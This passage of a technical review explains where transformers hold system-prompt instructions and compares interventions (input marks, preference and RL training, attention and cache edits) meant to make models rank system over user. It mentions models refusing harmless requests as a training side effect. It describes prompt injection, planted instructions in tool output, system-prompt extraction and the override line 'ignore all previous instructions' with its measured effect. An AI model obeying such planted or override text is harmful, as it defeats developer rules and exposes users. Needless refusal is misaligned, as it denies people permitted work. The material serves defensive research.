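# Where a system-prompt instruction is represented inside a transformer, and how the points of intervention compare

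## How a system prompt passes through a transformer, and how it loses to the user

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. Companies that build a product on such a model usually want it to follow certain rules whatever the customer types, such as answering only in English or saying nothing about competitors. The developer puts these rules in a system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation and should take priority over what the user writes. The user's messages should in turn take priority over whatever tools such as a web search return. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy, and an instruction that should take priority under it is called a privileged instruction.

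Many models follow the user anyway. Researchers have tried to correct this at almost every point where they can intervene in a model, by relabelling the input, retraining the network, shifting its attention, editing its stored intermediate results and adding vectors to its running computation. Each attempt implies a claim about where the model holds the instruction and why the instruction loses there. Some of these claims conflict, and judging between them requires some knowledge of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

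### From the chat template to the first word

Suppose the system prompt reads "Your entire response should be in English, no other language is allowed." The user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan and adds the same sentence with "French" in place of "English". *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on this pair of rules, among others.

A chat template, a fixed format that comes with the model, first joins the messages into one string, with a marker at the start of each message that names its role. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The system rule and the user's request are now two contiguous spans of one sequence, and a standard transformer has no reserved place for the system's span. The role markers are also tokens, and the model learned in training whatever authority they have. *Position, Role or Label?*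 (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which learned in post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run, to follow system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages.

The model next looks up a vector for each token. These vectors start the residual stream, which holds one vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) uses as an example a typical 7-billion-parameter model, in which each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

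Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (a small feed-forward network). The MLP processes each position separately. Attention is the only part of the model that carries information from one position to another, so the word "English" in the system prompt can influence the first word of the answer only through attention, either in one step or through intermediate positions.

Attention consists of many heads working side by side. At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, which expresses what the position is looking for; a key, by which other positions can find it; and a value, which is what it passes on. To produce its output at the last position *T* of the prompt, the head compares the query there with the key of every position *t* up to *T*, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in proportion:

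$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q_T \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s \le T} \exp(q_T \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_{t \le T} \alpha_t\, v_t$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and *α* is the attention weight. An output matrix maps *o* back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. Since the attention weights add up to one, more weight on the user's request leaves less for the system prompt's rule.

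After the last layer, the model compares the residual vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, or logit, and the token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conflict between English and French. In the failure the paper plots, the first token is "Je", and the attention weights used to predict it concentrate on the user's span rather than the system's, especially in the later layers. The model then predicts each later token from a response that already begins in French.

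### A toy head

Because each head adds its output to a running total, direct logit attribution (DLA) can measure how much of a token's final score came from a given head and, within that head, from a given stretch of the prompt. The contribution from source position *t* is its attention weight times the dot product of its value vector, after multiplication by the output matrix, and the token's unembedding vector. When the system prompt asks for English and the user asks for French, the useful measure is the score of an English opening such as "I" minus the score of "Je". A positive difference favours the system prompt over the user.

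Here is an invented head, with numbers simple enough to follow by hand.

| Span | Attention weight | Value contribution to the score difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| System rule | 0.05 | +4 | +0.20 |
| User request | 0.45 | −3 | −1.35 |
| Everything else | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | −1.15 |

If the rest of the model is neutral between the two languages, "Je" is ahead by 1.15 and the model follows the user's instruction. The system rule's value has a larger effect per unit of attention than the user's, but the rule is outweighed because it gets only a ninth of the user's attention weight.

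The total alone would not reveal this. A head that gave both spans a weight of 0.25, with values of +1 and −5.6, would also produce −1.15, but the problem would then be the values the spans pass on. Much of the disagreement between methods has this form. The output shows that the model did not follow the rule, but several different internal mechanisms could have produced that result.

Real models are more complicated than the toy. Zeng and colleagues count up to 1,024 heads in a Llama model of about 7 billion parameters, and those heads may have opposing effects. DLA in its usual form ignores the model's normalisation steps, and it counts only direct contributions. A head in an early layer can change what a later head attends to, or what a later MLP does, without directly adding to the score of "Je".

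### Prefill, the cache and decoding

The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called the prefill. At every layer, it saves each token's key and value in the KV cache. It then generates the response one token at a time, which is called decoding. For each new token, the model computes a query and compares that query with the saved keys, so it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt each time.

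In these models, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The system prompt comes first, so nothing in the user's message can change the keys and values of the English rule. The message does affect how much later positions draw on the rule and what else they draw on. Tokens in the user's message and the markers that open the assistant's turn can also attend to the system prompt and take in information from it, so by the time the model picks its first word, part of the rule's effect may already be carried by later tokens.

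The cache and the residual stream are not separate stores of the system prompt, because the model computes the cached keys and values from the residual stream. It does this with fixed operations, which are a normalisation, a multiplication by a weight matrix and, for keys, a rotation that encodes position. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, including SmolLM2-135M, three small Qwen models and Gemma 3-4B. Recomputing keys and values from the residual stream gave exactly the cached numbers, except for the keys in 29 of Gemma's 34 layers. Those layers attend to a sliding window of recent tokens and count position from the window's edge. Each model also generated the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it.

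This result is expected, because the architecture computes keys and values from the residual stream, as Qasim and colleagues acknowledge. So when an edit to the cache makes a model obey its system prompt, the instruction can't have been in the cache but absent from the residual stream. A change to the residual stream at layer 12 during prefill feeds into the queries, keys and values of every later layer, whereas a change to cached values after prefill affects only the positions the model computes afterwards. Changing the cached values also breaks the match that Qasim and colleagues measured, because the token's stored value no longer follows from its residual vector.

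### Where one can intervene

An intervention point is any place on this path that a researcher can change to alter the model's behaviour. Stanford NLP sorts the usual methods of controlling a model into four groups: prompting; steering vectors, which replace a residual vector *h* with *h* + *αw*, where *w* is a chosen direction and *α* is a strength setting (unrelated to attention weights); small trainable additions to the weights; and trained edits to the internal representations of chosen prompt tokens. Work on the instruction hierarchy needs a slightly finer division, because researchers now also target attention and the cache directly. The last column gives the part of the toy head that each method acts on.

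| Intervention point | When it acts | What it changes in the toy head |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, role markers and token embeddings | Before the first layer | Potentially every number, since the model computes them all from the input |
| Model weights, through training | Before deployment | Potentially every number, on every prompt |
| Attention weights (attention steering) | While chosen heads run | The 0.05 and the 0.45 |
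| Cached keys and values (cache editing) | After prefill | Values: the +4 and the −3. Keys: the weights |
| Residual stream (activation steering) | At chosen layers during the run | Adds a term of its own to the total, and can change the queries, keys and values of later layers |

A researcher can also boost the privileged span by scaling up its contribution, or suppress the conflicting span by scaling down its contribution.

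### Three meanings of "represented"

Papers on the subject often state that a model "represents" the instruction, or the conflict, at some location. The word is used for three claims of increasing strength.

The weakest claim is that the information can be read from the model's activations. Researchers test this by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model is about to follow the system prompt or the user. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can pick up, though the model itself may not use it.

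A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. The standard test is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Qasim and colleagues ran SmolLM2-135M on a question about the language spoken in France, replaced its residual stream at one layer with the one from a question about the capital of Australia, and got "Canberra" whichever layer they chose. Because they replaced the model's entire state at that layer, the result doesn't show where the model uses the information. Patching can show where an instruction acts only if it replaces a small part of that state.

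The third claim is that changing the representation is enough to make the model reliably follow the system prompt while still writing sensible text. A representation can affect the output without giving this much control. In the toy head, doubling the system's value from +4 to +8 raises the total only from −1.15 to −0.95, which is still negative, so the user's instruction still wins.

The gap between the first claim and the third has been observed in practice. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) predicted which side would win from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, but the direction that best separated the outcomes was of little use for steering.

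### How often the system prompt loses

Whether a model obeys its system prompt is easiest to measure when a short program can check the answer, so *Control Illusion*, by Geng and colleagues, uses rules that can be checked this way. It combines 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules: English or French, capitals or lower case, at least 300 words or fewer than 50, at least ten sentences or fewer than five, and two pairs about using or avoiding keywords. Putting each rule of a pair in the system prompt in turn gave 1,200 prompts, and the researchers also wrote a longer, more natural version of each. They tested three layouts, in which the system prompt contains only its rule, repeats the task as well, or adds that the model must always follow the rule. A response counts as system compliance only if it satisfies the system's rule and not the user's, so a text half in English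 and half in French counts as compliance with neither.

The first two columns of figures below are for the short prompts. The last averages over all three layouts and both prompt lengths.

| Model | One rule, no conflict (%) | System compliance, plain layout (%) | System compliance, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 16.4 |
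| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 40.8 |

The first column, the baseline for the others, shows that the models followed a single rule 74.8 to 90.8% of the time across short and long prompts, so inability to follow the rules explains little of the drop when they conflict. Model size also explains little of it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did only somewhat better than the 8-billion one, and GPT-4o did worse on average than its smaller version. The models seldom mentioned the contradiction. Llama-3.1-70B did so most often, in 20.3% of its answers, and Qwen2.5-7B almost never did.

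Models' default preferences complicate these results. When Geng and colleagues put both rules in the user's message, with no ranking between them, every model tended to write in lower case and leave the keywords out. A model that tends to write in lower case will appear to follow the system prompt whenever it asks for lower case. Testing every pair in both directions averages this bias out of the overall figure, but the result of any single conflict may still reflect the model's default as much as the instruction's rank. In the language conflict, Qwen2.5-7B followed the user every time. The language the instructions are written in also matters. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that compliance with the system over the user shifts as either instruction moves between English, French and four other languages.

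Balp-Straffon and colleagues turned the comparison with a shared message into a measurement. Their benchmark has 41 conflicts over language, format, word choice, tone, syntax and content, each with its own checking program, and 114,800 prompts per model in all. They ran four conditions:

- the rule in the system prompt and only a task from the user
- the rule in the user's message and no system prompt
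- opposing rules in the two places
- opposing rules side by side in the user's message

In the first two conditions all eight models scored at least 0.94. In the third, system compliance ran from 0.10, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 0.96.

The fourth condition, the same-channel control, measures how often the first of two rules wins when both come from the user. Subtracting that rate from system compliance under plain wording gives the effect of moving a rule into the system prompt, which Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the system authority delta. The delta is positive for Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19). It is close to zero for Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03) and Gemma-3-27B (+0.02). For Gemma-3-27B, this may be because its chat template has no system role and pastes the system text into the user's turn. The delta is negative for Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), Llama-3.1-8B (−0.29) and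 Llama-3.3-70B (−0.26), which follow a rule less often when it is in the system prompt than when it comes first in the user's message.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues call this last group "anti-hierarchy", which may be too strong. Their control keeps the two rules constant but not the distance between them. In the shared message the rules are next to each other, whereas in the real conflict they are in separate turns and the user's rule is right next to the task. A model that simply favours whatever is in the latest turn would also score below zero, regardless of whether the earlier rule was in a system prompt. The control does show that putting a rule in the system slot gives it no advantage in these three models, which a compliance rate alone could not have shown.

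The groups also respond differently to forceful wording. When the user's message opened by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, the two Llamas' system compliance fell to 0.02 or lower, while the models in the first group had no comparable drop. A sternly worded system prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 0.27 but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's.

The models in *Control Illusion* date from 2024, and leading models have improved a great deal since. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations five times each on 2,323 conflicts, 499 of them between system and user and the rest between the user and text planted in a tool's output. Average compliance was 84.6% in system-user conflicts and 69.6% in user-tool conflicts. GPT 5.4 at medium reasoning effort kept the system's rule against the user in 98.3% of cases, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning switched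 on in 95.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1%. At the low end, Qwen 3 235B-A22B did so in 60.4%. Scores for both kinds of conflict together ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. McCauley and colleagues pass any answer that preserves the higher-ranking rule, so a refusal can count when the rule is a prohibition, while Geng and colleagues required the answer to carry out the system's rule. The averages also combine results that vary widely by type of rule. Models stayed within permitted topics 93.8% of the time but followed rules about which tools they may call only 71.0% of the time, and they obeyed a ban on all tool calls in only 53.2% of cases. High scores with two privilege levels also don't necessarily carry over to tests with many. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a GPT-5.4 score of 39.5% on ManyIH-Bench,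 which tests conflicts among up to 12 levels, compared with more than 99% on conventional two-level tests. Part of that drop is probably due to harder tasks, since half of the ManyIH-Bench tasks are coding problems that must also pass unit tests.

Much of the internal evidence about where the instruction sits comes from the models that obey it least, because looking inside a model requires its weights and a repair is easiest to see where the failure is severe. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did all their steering on Llama-3.1-8B, which they picked because it almost never follows the system prompt. Zeng and colleagues report their *Control Illusion* results on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, the three weakest models in the table above. Explanations of why those models fail to follow the system prompt may not apply to Gemma-4-31B, which usually follows it.

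Wording alone accounts for some of the remaining failures. McCauley and colleagues tested the same system rules at three levels of strictness on the same 99 scenarios. A plain statement of the rule gave 78.3% compliance on average. Adding clauses that closed loopholes and told the model to disregard attempts to override the rule raised the average to 93.2%, and raised Qwen 3 235B-A22B's compliance from 33.1% to 70.6%. The strictest version also prescribed the exact refusal the model should give, and average compliance fell to 85.0% because an answer now had to both follow the rule and use the prescribed refusal. In *Control Illusion*, by contrast, telling Qwen2.5-7B that it must always follow the system's rule raised its compliance on the short prompts only from 10.1% to 11.8%.

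## The case for marking the instruction at the input or in training

However strictly a system-prompt rule is worded, it reaches the model as ordinary tokens, and a user can type equally strict ones. A standard transformer looks up the same vector for the word "English" whether the developer or the user wrote it. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the trouble with instruction hierarchies to this lack of distinction. On their view, a model can rank instructions reliably only if its input encodes the source of every token and training has taught it to use that information. A model may fail because it never learned to use a mark in its input, or because it relies on a mark that the user can copy.

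### Marks in the text

The simplest way to mark an instruction is with the role markers in a chat template. Wu and colleagues object that only a few tokens carry the role, so the signal may fade over a long document, and that an attacker who knows the markers can copy them into a message.

Datamarking, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, deals with the fading. The application puts a chosen character between the words of an untrusted text, so that "send the report today" becomes "send^the^report^today". The system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked with that character.

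Datamarking requires no training. But the model relies on the system prompt to interpret the mark, so the method is unreliable in a model that often ignores its system prompt. Datamarking is also meant for material such as web pages, whose instructions the model should never follow. User messages are harder to handle because the model should follow most of the instructions in them.

### A learned vector for each role

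Wu and colleagues move the mark out of the text and into the vectors that start the residual stream. Their method, Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), adds a vector for the token's role to the vector for the token itself:

$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m]$$

Here $x_m$ is the token at position *m*, and $h_m$ is 0 for system text, 1 for the user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. The application sets $h_m$ according to where the text came from, so a user can't change it by typing. In a model with 4,096 entries per vector, the four role vectors add only 16,384 numbers. A pretrained model hasn't learned to use these vectors, so Wu and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights along with them.

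Their first experiment used Llama-2-13B and about 50,000 ordinary instruction examples. They then planted an instruction to write a certain word in the data the model was processing, and counted how often the model left the word out of its answer. With reserved delimiter tokens, the model resisted 50.6% of these attacks, and with role vectors, 66.4%. On the hardest of the four attack types, resistance rose from 7.2% to 40.4%. General ability barely changed.

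Changing the training data improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks more than adding role vectors did. When Wu and colleagues added training examples of planted instructions with answers that ignored them, the delimiter model's resistance rose from 50.7% to 82.9%. Role vectors without those examples raised it by only 10.3 points. Using both brought it to 90.3%.

This experiment treated system and user text as one role, so it measures only whether the model separates instructions from outside data. Further experiments on Llama-3-8B kept the two roles separate. In these, role vectors raised resistance to planted instructions by 5 to 25 points, depending on the training data, and resistance to system-prompt extraction by at least 10 points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

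Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, object that a role vector shifts every token in a span by the same amount, whatever the token means. They give each role another learned vector, a segment query embedding, which serves as the query in a small attention step before the model's first layer. That step summarises each span, with a mask that stops tokens drawing on any span but their own. Another attention step then mixes the summaries across the whole prompt. The model's input becomes

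$$e_m = e_m^{\text{Tok}} + e_m^{\text{Seg}} + \lambda\, c_m$$

where $c_m$ is the result of the two steps at position *m* and *λ* is a learned strength. The additions enlarge the model by 1.67% and slow it by 3.9%. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, once on clean data and once with attacks included. The attack figures below average over four types, and the capability score comes from a model that judged the answers to ordinary requests.

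| Marks | Attack success, clean training (%) | Attack success, training with attacks (%) | Capability, clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text labels | 46.5 | 26.3 | 84.9 |
| Reserved delimiters | 50.7 | 15.4 | 84.2 |
| Delimiters and role vectors | 33.4 | 3.1 | 78.6 |
| Delimiters, role vectors and segment queries | 26.3 | 1.7 | 83.6 |

Segment queries recovered most of the capability lost with role vectors. Without the other two marks, they left attack success at 46.5%, the same as with text labels. Because $c_m$ depends on the words in the prompt, whoever writes a span also has some influence over its mark, but none over the role vector.

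### A rotation for data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a mark that needs no learned parameters. Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. For data tokens, the model splits the vector into pairs of entries and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$e_m = R\,E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m], \qquad R:\ (a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$$

The dot product of a pair with its rotated version is $-ab + ba = 0$, so each word's data vector is at right angles to its instruction vector. Rotation also leaves the length unchanged. The rotation is fixed, but the model still has to learn what it means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, on 51,800 ordinary instruction examples with no attacks among them. For comparison, they trained the same models with ISE and, separately, with delimiters plus a prompt explaining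 which part was instruction and which was data.

Their main test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. Compared with the delimiter models, the rotation raised this score by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B), mostly without loss of usefulness.

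The effect on attacks was less consistent. Averaged over the six models, the success rate of instructions hidden in text fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark. On another, with unfamiliar attacks, it fell from 45% to 36%, but Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B account for nearly all of that drop, and Llama 2 7B became slightly more vulnerable. In the four tests closest to a conflict between system prompt and user, the user attacks the system's instructions directly. The success rate fell by 8.6, 9.4 and 2.7 points on three of these and stayed at about 72% on the fourth.

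Zverev and colleagues found almost no benefit from ISE, which is hard to reconcile with the gains that Wu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues measured on similar data. Training may explain part of the difference. Unlike a rotation, which is at full strength from the start, a learned role vector works only if training moves it far enough, and Zverev and colleagues chose among learning rates that went as low as a twentieth of the rate in the other two studies.

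Their measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B suggest another reason. They trained probes at each layer to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With the rotation, the probes were perfect at the input and stayed the most accurate at later layers. With ISE, the probes were also perfect at the input but later fell to about the level of the delimiter model, whose probes became reliable only after several layers.

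Even a model with only text marks represents which tokens are data within a few layers, yet it still obeys many planted instructions, so a readable role is not enough to prevent this. Zverev and colleagues also showed that the rotated model does use its mark. When they gave the planted instruction's tokens their ordinary, unrotated vectors and changed nothing else, the model carried out the instruction almost twice as often.

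ASIDE as tested separates only instructions from data, so it does not distinguish a system prompt from a user's request, which are both instructions. More rotations could mark more ranks, but Zverev and colleagues left that to later work.

### Does a shared representation make failure certain?

A stronger version of the argument holds that no amount of training can make up for the lack of a protected mark. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof. The property they want is that a model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse or to authorise a tool call, depend on what the untrusted text means and never on how it is encoded. For a trusted prompt *s* and untrusted texts *u* and *u′*,

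$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; C(s, u) = C(s, u')$$

where *C* gives the probabilities of the control decisions and ≡ means "has the same meaning". A request that the model refuses in plain text, for example, should get the same refusal when someone rewrites it in a computer encoding.

Pant and colleagues base their argument on three assumptions about the architecture: trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers, any separation between them relies on something the user can also write, and the same computation produces the control decisions.

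1. If trusted and untrusted text produce overlapping internal vectors, no classifier can always tell them apart. When both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions: 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time.
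2. Attention sums the values of trusted and untrusted tokens, so untrusted text enters the computation behind each control decision.
3. There are endless ways to encode the same request, and training covers only finitely many. Correct behaviour on those doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

They conclude that no defence inside the shared computation can guarantee the property. This follows, but it is close to the familiar point that testing can't prove a system safe. In the last step of the proof, they also infer that because there is no guarantee for some new encoding, the model fails on that encoding. That inference is invalid, because a model may generalise correctly to text it has never seen. A model that refused every request is another counterexample, since it would satisfy the property with all its layers shared.

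A model could also have this property without obeying the hierarchy, for example by always letting the user override the system prompt, whatever the encoding.

The evidence that the internal vectors overlap is also thin beyond the raw token vectors, which overlap because both kinds of text use the same words. For later layers, Pant and colleagues assume overlap and support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. The statistical distance they measured between system prompts and users' messages peaked at layer 8 and declined towards the output. But two distributions can be a moderate distance apart by this measure without overlapping at all. The two sets of text also differed in wording and subject, so the distance doesn't isolate the effect of role.

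Pant and colleagues' own attacks didn't produce the predicted failure. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five, although the wording and length of the refusals changed. The paper's practical case rests on earlier work in which meaningless strings, found by automated search, turned refusals into compliance, which shows that the property does fail in real models. The theorem gives no rate of failure, so a developer can't use it to predict whether one attack in three will succeed or one in a million.

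A token's position in the prompt only suggests who wrote it. Delimiters are tokens in the model's vocabulary, so any that a user manages to enter have the same embeddings as genuine ones. An application can prevent this by refusing to convert user text into reserved tokens, but users can still imitate delimiters with ordinary characters.

The theorem would not apply to a model that receives a source label set by the application, provided that no user can write the label and it survives through every layer. The model would then no longer have to infer the source from material that users could forge. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example. Users can't forge its rotation, but the model applies it only once, at the input, and later layers can mix it with other information until it is lost. Rotated tokens still contribute to the attention sum, and the model still has to learn to disregard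 the instructions they contain. A model outside the theorem's assumptions can therefore remain vulnerable, and some attacks do succeed against ASIDE. A hard guarantee needs a stricter mechanism, such as an attention mask that blocks untrusted tokens from certain computations, or a separate program that decides which tool calls to allow.

### Models also infer role from style

Even if a mark can't be forged, a model may also rely on other clues to identify a text's role. In ordinary conversation data, text in user tags also sounds like a user, so a model can learn to recognise either the tags or the style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) separates the two. The researchers wrapped passages of web text that contained no instructions in the tags of five different roles, using the same passages for each role, and trained probes to identify the role. Because only the tags varied, the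 probes could learn only what the tags had contributed to the activations.

When text was written in the style of one role but tagged as another, the same probes tended to classify it by its style. They also classified planted text that imitated a trusted role as that role. The researchers conclude that injections work because the model represents the text as coming from a source it trusts. Probe readings alone can't establish this causal claim; that would take an intervention like Zverev and colleagues' embedding swap.

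This result complicates the case for better marks. If tags and style nearly always agree during training, training does little to make a model rely on the tags, however clear they are. To teach that reliance, the training data would need many cases in which tag and style disagree and the tag is right.

### Training the ranking

Changing the weights is a separate intervention that can alter what the model does with an input without changing the input itself. OpenAI's Wallace and colleagues, who introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024, trained models to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflict.

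Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the intended behaviour as a rule. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $C_i$ the responses that role *i* allows, counting from the highest rank down. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response is in both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the system prompt says "English only" and the user asks for a blog post in French, the request for French is dropped. The rule for dropping requests has to apply to each instruction separately, because if $C_i$ covered everything the user asked for, one conflict would cancel the blog post as well.

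The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers. Geng and colleagues tried it on their own set of conflicting instructions and found gains for only some types of rule, even though the rules were simple and the training and test prompts used the same writing tasks.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt *x*, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. The most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

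$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where *π* is the model in training, $\pi_0$ a frozen copy of the starting model, *σ* the logistic function and *β* a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer more than it used to. This suits the instruction hierarchy, because the two answers can differ in whose instruction they follow and in little else. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes an inexpensive way to make such pairs. The system and the user each ask for a different operation on a text, and a short Python program for each operation produces the two answers, so no person or model has to write or grade them.

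Marks and preference training can also work together. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hierarchies of up to five levels, using delimiters, ISE and a weighted form of DPO. The model followed the hierarchy better than with standard DPO and refused harmless requests half as often. Removing components one at a time showed that ISE mainly controlled how readily the model refused. If that holds elsewhere, some of the benefit of role vectors may come from a general tendency to refuse instructions in certain spans, not from a ranking of instructions.

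In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that pass a check. Guo and colleagues used it to train GPT-5-Mini on tasks that would be easy without a conflicting instruction, such as including a given word or keeping a PIN secret. During training, a second model wrote the conflicting message, tested drafts against the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them, so the attacks became harder to resist as the defence improved. A Python program checked only whether the answer followed the higher-ranked rule. A model could pass many such checks by refusing everything, so the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusal as failure.

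Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, but the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

The trained model scored 95% in conflicts between system and user, up from 84%, and improved by a similar amount in conflicts between developer and user. In conflicts between system and developer, it stayed at 86%. It may have learned to give less weight to instructions from users and tools without learning a general order of roles, or the training may have contained few conflicts between system and developer.

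Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained smaller models to reason about conflicts between system and user instructions before answering. Their dataset has 7,192 prompts, half of them rewritten so that the user's instruction contradicts the system's, and a program checks each answer. They also tested the untrained models with reasoning switched on, and with a hint in the system prompt to compare the two instructions and follow the system's. The figures are scores on the conflict portion of IHEval, a separate benchmark.

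| Model | No reasoning (%) | Reasoning (%) | Reasoning and hint (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2 | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9 | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |

For the four smaller models, training added at least 17 points to the best untrained score. On Qwen3-8B, Zheng and colleagues repeated the training with random rewards and saw no gain, so the improvement depended on rewarding the right answers. Supervised fine-tuning of all the weights also improved compliance, but it made general reasoning substantially worse.

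The largest model's results count against the view that models need a better mark. Reasoning and a hint raised its score from 42.9% to 91.0% with its ordinary chat template and no change to its weights, and training added only 1.5 points. Its input must already have encoded the source of each instruction well enough for these conflicts, but by default the model did not reliably use that information. This may not hold for conflicts written by a determined attacker, who can imitate the cues that the model relies on.

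### What training shows about location

None of these results shows where in the network the ranking changed. Full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can alter every layer, and Guo et al. and Zheng et al. evaluate their models by the text the models produce. A trained model might attend more to the system rule, draw a stronger value vector from it, or detect the conflict in a middle layer and adjust the computation in later layers.

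Training can be narrowed to selected attention heads. In *Don’t Forget the Enjoin*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that role tags correspond to no fixed pattern of attention, so attention drifts to the user when instructions conflict. Their method, FocalLoRA, finds the heads that respond to conflicts and trains only those. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction *BA* from two thin matrices. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, they report a 35.52% rise in system compliance from tuning 0.0188% of the parameters, or about 1.5 million.

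*Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) applies a similar method to groups of cooperating models. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, most of the heads that responded to conflicts were in the middle layers. The researchers used preference pairs to train corrections to the attention matrices of the layers where those heads were concentrated, and left the MLPs frozen. They gave more weight to tokens on which the selected heads had more influence.

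These experiments show that a small change to the attention matrices can be enough to improve compliance. They don't show that the original fault was there, because a correction in the middle layers could make up for a weak signal from earlier ones. They also don't distinguish between the toy head's two explanations, attention weights and values, because *Diagnose, Localize, Align* corrects the query, key, value and output matrices together.

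A claim about particular heads also needs a comparison in which other heads get the same training. Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison for their method, which steers heads while the model runs and requires no training. Steering a random half of the heads worked much worse than steering the ones that DLA had selected, and made the output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads that DLA had not selected was worse still, and in some settings the model obeyed its system prompt less often than with no steering.

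## The case for changing attention

Shi and colleagues retrained attention heads because they believed that attention drifts to the user when instructions conflict. If this drift is the whole problem, retraining may be unnecessary, because the system rule's keys and values are still intact when the model starts its answer. A developer could then correct the model as it runs by shifting attention back to the rule.

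Several methods change attention without changing the prompt or the model's parameters. They differ in which heads they adjust and how they set the strength of the adjustment. They were designed to make models follow instructions more reliably in general, so most of their tests use an instruction that nothing else in the prompt contradicts.

### How a boost changes every weight

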